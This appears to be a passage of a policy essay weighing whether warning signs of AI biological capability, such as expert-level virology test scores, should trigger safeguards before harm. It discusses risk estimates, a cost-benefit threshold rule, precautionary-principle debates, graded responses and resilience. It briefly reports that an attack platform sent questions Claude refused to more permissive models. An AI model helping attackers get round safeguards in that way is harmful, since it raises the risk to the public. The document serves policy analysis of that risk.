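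| EU code of practice | The company's finding that a risk is unacceptable | The company reduces the risk before proceeding, or restricts or withdraws the model |

Only the EU code contains a trigger that requires a company to change how it handles a model before anyone has been harmed. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the code is a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires every developer of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that do not.

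Even so, each company defines its own tiers. Two developers with equally capable models could define them differently, and one might have to add safeguards while the other went ahead without them. The Commission can question a tier that seems too lenient, but it has no agreed biological result to compare the tier with. Panjabi's signs could provide one if regulators set a number for each sign and chose who would measure it.

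## Should warning signs trigger action before harm? The argument and its objections

Anthropic and OpenAI have both added safeguards to models that nobody had shown to be dangerous, and Panjabi wants governments to agree in advance which signs should make them act. The case for acting this early has five premises:

1. Expert-level test scores show that models hold scarce knowledge.
2. A lack of that knowledge is a real barrier to misuse.
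3. Some people would use the knowledge to do harm.
4. The harm could be vast and irreversible, and conclusive proof may come only from an incident.
5. Precautions cost less than the harm they would avert on average.

If all five premises are true, a credible sign of danger justifies action before anyone is harmed. But most of the premises are matters of degree, so the strength of the conclusion depends on how well each one holds up against the objections.

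### Knowledge beyond the internet

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the published research and concluded that it did not support popular concerns about AI and biological weapons. They found that accounts of how a model would raise the risk were speculative and that the methods for testing those accounts were immature. In one early exercise, students used chatbots to plan an attack, but no group tried the task with only the internet. Three later studies made that comparison. RAND and OpenAI found no statistically significant benefit, and Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without making clear whether it was significant. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had worked on all three.

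Peppin and colleagues wanted this comparison in order to assess "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. This is the right measure for judging a safeguard, since blocking an answer that anyone can look up prevents very little.

Later evidence has weakened their objection. Novices who took the Virology Capabilities Test did far better with models than with the internet alone, so at least on those questions, models provided help that internet searches did not. Peppin and colleagues also thought that language models without specialised biological data or abilities were unlikely to pose a risk, but a few months later, general-purpose models outscored most of the virologists who took the test.

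Open-weight models that outscore virologists are now available on the internet. A filter on one company's model may therefore add little protection, even though AI has increased the overall danger. Marginal risk helps in judging whether one safeguard is worthwhile, but it is a poor measure of how much AI as a whole has changed the risk.

### One barrier among several

Even where knowledge is scarce, the lack of it may not be what stops people from carrying out a biological attack. Peppin and colleagues describe a chain of steps from malicious intention to designing, making, testing and releasing a biological agent. Information helps mainly at the early stages, and they knew of no study linking better information from a language model to success at the later ones. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

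This objection is strongest if some later stage stops almost everyone, because better advice would then change little. That premise is plausible but has little direct support from laboratory work. The 2025 laboratory trial was too small to settle the question, and researchers still disagree about how much hands-on skill matters.

If very few people have the skills, a model that taught those skills to others could make a large difference. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers a future model that enables an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus, and also helps them plan an attack. Righetti estimates that, without new safeguards, the number of people able to engineer a virus would rise from about 89,000 (range 23,000 to 405,000) to 981,000 (range 206,000 to 4.9 million). Both figures are very uncertain, and the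 2025 trial found no sign of an effect this large.

### Few attackers among many capable people

Biological attacks are rare, and if hardly anyone wants to cause mass harm, spreading the ability to do so may not matter much. Righetti accepts that attackers are rare and assumes that fewer than one in a million capable people would try to make a virus for an attack in a given year.

Even on that assumption, Righetti estimates that the future model would raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by an individual or a very small group from 0.15% to 1.0%. The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only about sevenfold because Righetti expects people with less training to be less likely to try. The ranges are again wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% without the model and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates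 were lower, at 0.1% without the model and 0.6% with it.

These figures counter the claim that the danger is negligible because such attacks are rare. But they are based on very few attempts, so nobody can measure how often others would try if an attack became easier.

A larger survey shows how unstable such estimates can be. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters on the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect AI to match such a team until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already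 had.

The median should then have risen to about 1.5%. Yet when the institute surveyed another group later in 2025, before the results of the laboratory trial were known, the median was still 0.3%. The two surveys involved different people and defined an outbreak slightly differently, so the comparison is imperfect. But they suggest that experts find a high score more alarming when they imagine it than after it happens. Experts had also underestimated how quickly models would improve, and later overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory. Their forecasts show what they believe, but are a weak basis for a precise estimate of risk.

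### Waiting for proof

Peppin and colleagues begin their conclusion with Carl Sagan's maxim that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". They write that dismissing the danger would be irresponsible, but they regard it as a future risk rather than an immediate one. They want policy to aim for more precise accounts of how a model would cause harm, instead of requiring tests that lack scientific rigour.

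Stephen Casper, who helped write that review, later warned of the opposite mistake. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that requiring too much evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point to the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when calls for more evidence helped delay regulation and protect industry. They propose that regulators start by making risks easier to find and study, and they list 15 goals for doing so.

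The two positions are compatible, since weak evidence can be a reason to investigate further without being a reason to assume safety. The comparison with tobacco is limited, though, because smoking was already killing people in the 1960s and researchers could count the deaths. Nobody can yet count deaths from AI-assisted biological attacks, and a government that required such a count before acting would have to wait for the kind of disaster it wanted to prevent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours a broader idea of evidence that includes simulations, adversarial tests and historical experience as well as observed harm.

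Even an attack might not quickly settle whether AI models are dangerous. SecureBio notes that the investigations of Aum Shinrikyo and of the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States took years, and proving that a model had made the difference would be harder still. It concludes that governments and companies will have to accept more uncertainty than drug regulators do. It also argues that people who reject all tests of models are demanding better evidence than anyone can get, because trials are expensive and new models come out quickly.

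The difficulty of getting strong evidence is a good reason not to wait for it indefinitely, but it does not make the available evidence any stronger. SecureBio also considers a missed danger far worse than a false alarm, but whether that is true depends on the response to the alarm. Having a company run another test does little harm, while keeping a useful model from every virologist could delay treatments.

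### When a precaution is worth its cost

A simple rule combines these considerations. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, meaning that a model would substantially help people who want to cause mass harm. Let *C* be the cost of a precaution, and *L* the loss it would avert if the danger is real. The precaution costs *C* either way, but averts *L* only if the danger is real. On average, acting is better than not acting when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or

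*p* > *C* / *L*

*L* is an average over many possible years, most of which would pass without an attack, so it already allows for the rarity of attackers. The following annual figures are invented:

| Precaution | Cost | Loss averted if the danger is real | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on a few virology topics | $0.5 billion | $50 billion | 1% |
| Same filter, but 90% of attackers switch to another model | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | 10% |
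| Block on most of virology | $10 billion | $50 billion | 20% |
| Same block, but 90% of attackers switch | $10 billion | $5 billion | Never |

Someone who put the probability at 5% would adopt the narrow filter if attackers could not switch, and reject the other three options. The last option's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits even if the danger were certain.

The cost to medicine is one of the hardest figures to estimate. If a block delayed a vaccine that would have saved thousands of lives, an estimate of $10 billion could be far too low. The harm is also easy to overlook because nobody can name the people who would have lived if a treatment had arrived sooner.

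How many attackers would switch to another model is also uncertain. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. At least one group has already switched, since the platform in Anthropic's first disclosed case sent more permissive models the questions that Claude would refuse. But not every attacker would know which model to use instead, and a filter on the leading model blocks help that no other model can yet give.

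Estimates of the loss vary even more. Righetti's central estimate for the future model is an average of about 12,000 extra deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion. The $50 billion in the table is half of that. A rough comparison of the ends of Righetti's ranges gives between about 1,000 and 270,000 extra deaths. If the narrow filter averted half the loss in each case, the probability needed to justify it would be about 11% at the low end and 0.04% at the high end, so two people who accept the same test results and the same rule could still disagree about whether to act.

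Experts in the 2025 survey put the annual risk at 0.3% at baseline, 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a particular virus, and 0.4% if strong precautions were also in place. The precautions would therefore remove almost nine-tenths of the increase. They included closed weights and protection against jailbreaks for leading models, as well as laws making DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. The forecast supports combining company safeguards with regulation, but it is much weaker evidence of what one company's filter would achieve while others released their weights.

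Under this rule, a high score should trigger action only if it raises the probability of danger above the threshold for action. In the earlier example, a high score raised the probability that a model was dangerous from 20% to 33%, while a low score cut it to about 1%. If the threshold is 10%, the precaution was already justified before the test, and only a low score would change the decision. This supports the practice of requiring safeguards until a company has ruled out the danger.

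People who distrust a single probability may still be able to use the rule. *'We simply do not know'* distinguishes hazards with a known probability, hazards with a known range of probabilities, and hazards to which analysts cannot assign probabilities at all. If everyone agrees that *p* is between 2% and 15%, the rule justifies the narrow filter, which has a 1% threshold, but not the broad block, which has a 20% threshold. The rule cannot be applied if nobody can defend even a range.

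### Weak and strong precautionary principles

Philosophers and lawyers have long debated what to do when there are warning signs but no harm yet, mostly in the cases of pollution, climate change and genetically modified crops. They usually start from a "precautionary principle", but the name covers several different ideas.

The United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. It states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists drew up a stronger version, the Wingspread statement, in 1998. It calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even before scientists have fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

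Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the principle's strongest versions forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. For example, releasing a model without virology filters might help an attacker, while adding them might delay a vaccine. A principle that banned any possible threat to health would ban both options.

Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice some risks and neglect others. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so they worry more about a possible attack than about a treatment that is never developed. They also tend to focus on how terrible an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is. Both habits could distort judgements about AI and pandemics. But Sunstein accepts that a low risk of disaster can justify considerable expense, as with measures against terrorism.

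Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that he attacks a version few people hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that most formulations apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and not acting are often unequal. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs interprets the strong principle as a rule about who must produce evidence. Companies would have to study the dangers of their products before anyone was harmed, but would not have to eliminate all risk.

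Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes sense for AI companies because they control the models and the test results. A developer has a reason not to look too closely if its model counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, but having to show that the danger is low gives it a reason to test properly. Anthropic's 2025 policy worked in roughly this way. The result then depends on the standard of proof, since nobody could show that a capable model will never help an attacker.

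Even a catastrophic threat does not justify every precaution. The philosopher Neil Manson divides a precautionary principle into three parts: the damage it aims to prevent, how much people must know about the threat, and the remedy. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) describes his objection to a version that requires a remedy whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. That version resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that the possibility of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. Critics of the wager reply that some other god might punish believers. In the same way, a precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. For example, a filter on an AI model could block help to a laboratory trying to stop a pandemic.

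The remedy is to require some real evidence, but Turner and Hartzell think that the more evidence a principle requires, the less useful it is in the uncertain cases for which people wanted it. They also find the Rio version too weak, because a company could comply with it while taking no precautions, as long as it never gave uncertainty as its reason. Other philosophers answer that the Rio version is still useful because it rules out a common excuse. On that view, a developer could not refuse cheap safeguards merely because no laboratory trial had proved its model dangerous.

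Stephen Gardiner tries to find a middle way using "maximin", the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is too cautious for general use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option worth 7 or 6 and another worth 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, even though the second could yield 15. Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions: nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threat is realistic.

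Expert-level virology models arguably meet three of these conditions, since the estimates vary enormously, a pandemic would be unacceptable, and the threat is at least plausible. The condition about gains is more difficult because most people would lose little from a filter on a few dangerous methods, but many would care a great deal about medical advances that a ban on biology models might prevent. Maximin also works best when the cautious option guarantees a tolerable outcome, and no filter can guarantee one while open models are available and pandemics arise naturally.

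*There is no core to precaution* objects to Gardiner's whole approach, arguing that no single rule captures the varied ways people take care. For decisions about AI, a scale that links the evidence to the response is probably more useful than one principle. On the economist Alan Randall's scale, the remedy should be more powerful when the strength of the evidence and the seriousness of the threat both exceed certain levels.

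### Graded responses

Developers and governments can respond to warning signs in several ways, some far more burdensome than others, although the argument is often presented as a choice between acting and waiting.

| Response | Main cost | If the alarm is false | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More testing | Money and staff time | The results remain useful | Gives no protection in the meantime |
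| Restricted access | Refused questions and vetting of researchers | The developer can relax the limits | Attackers may switch models |
| Delayed release | Everyone waits for the benefits | Nobody can recover the lost time | Works only until a rival catches up |
| Stronger defences outside the model | Public money and work for suppliers | They still help against other threats | Needs many organisations to cooperate |

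The decision rule requires less evidence for a response that causes little disruption than for a more disruptive one. More testing is worthwhile even when the danger is quite unlikely, especially if the result could change a later decision. Restricting a few topics requires a higher probability of danger, and delaying a whole model requires a higher one still.

Building a safeguard is also a separate decision from switching it on. In the post for METR, Righetti advises building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, partly because filters for biological and other weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Early use also lets developers find weaknesses and reduce the number of harmless scientific questions that a model refuses.

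Suppose a filter costs $20 million and takes six months to build, and would prevent $50 billion a year in losses if the danger were real. Having it ready six months sooner would then prevent $25 billion in losses. Starting early is worthwhile if the chance that the company will need the filter in those six months exceeds 0.08%, which is less than a tenth of the 1% needed to justify using it. A company could therefore reasonably build a filter while still doubting that it should switch the filter on.

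The strength of the response should also depend on more than a test score. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* assigns risk tiers according to a model's ability, how easily people can access it, and how much harm misuse could cause, so the same ability can belong in different tiers. Detailed virology advice might need few restrictions inside a supervised laboratory and much stronger ones in a free chatbot. The review rates ordinary data analysis as low risk, but rates AI that runs laboratory work by itself as high risk because the danger grows as people supervise it less.

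Someone also has to decide who bears the burden of precautions. Turner and Hartzell point out that every precaution imposes one, and that the Wingspread statement does not specify who should bear it. With virology filters, much of the burden falls on researchers who have done nothing wrong. A company that restricts their access could reduce the unfairness by paying for quick vetting and answering appeals. Governments could also help institutions that lack the staff to complete the checks.

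### The case for resilience

Some researchers think the debate focuses too much on the models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation in November to study how society can adapt to advanced AI. They expect models to keep improving quickly and to remain widely available, so they want defences that still work when dangerous people have capable models. They call resilience "the most neglected component today". Kapoor and Bommasani also helped write the sceptical 2024 review, so their position does not depend on believing that current models are dangerous.

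Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. To build it in biology, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends better screening of synthetic DNA orders, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and using AI to assess how risky new compounds are. It also suggests that governments ask trusted experts to look for gaps in these defences by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help.

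Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this with strict limits on which models companies may release. They think a restriction needs a stronger justification if it responds to harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who did not cause the danger, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They also argue that enforcement would become more intrusive over time, because a government trying to stop capable models from spreading would eventually have to control open-weight releases and perhaps license ordinary access. They compare this to nuclear weapons controls, which have been enormously expensive but at least somewhat enforceable because a weapon needs enriched uranium, whereas AI models have no equivalent physical bottleneck.

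This argument is strong against relying on model restrictions alone, but weaker against narrow filters, which a company can add without new government powers and remove if they prove unnecessary. Unlike AI models, biological attacks have physical bottlenecks, which the proposed measures exploit. Laws requiring DNA screening would also burden suppliers and honest customers before any AI-assisted attack had happened, so resilience measures can be precautionary too. But depending on the measure, they also protect against accidents, natural outbreaks or attackers without AI, which makes the burden easier to justify if the warning about AI turns out to be wrong.

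Resilience takes longer to build than a filter. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US government has a poor record on all of these. They also accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They estimate that limiting a model's spread gains a few months at most. Those months have real value if suppliers use them to close a known gap in screening, but very little if nobody has started the work. A company that removed its virology filters because resilience is the better long-term answer would leave the public less protected until those defences exist.
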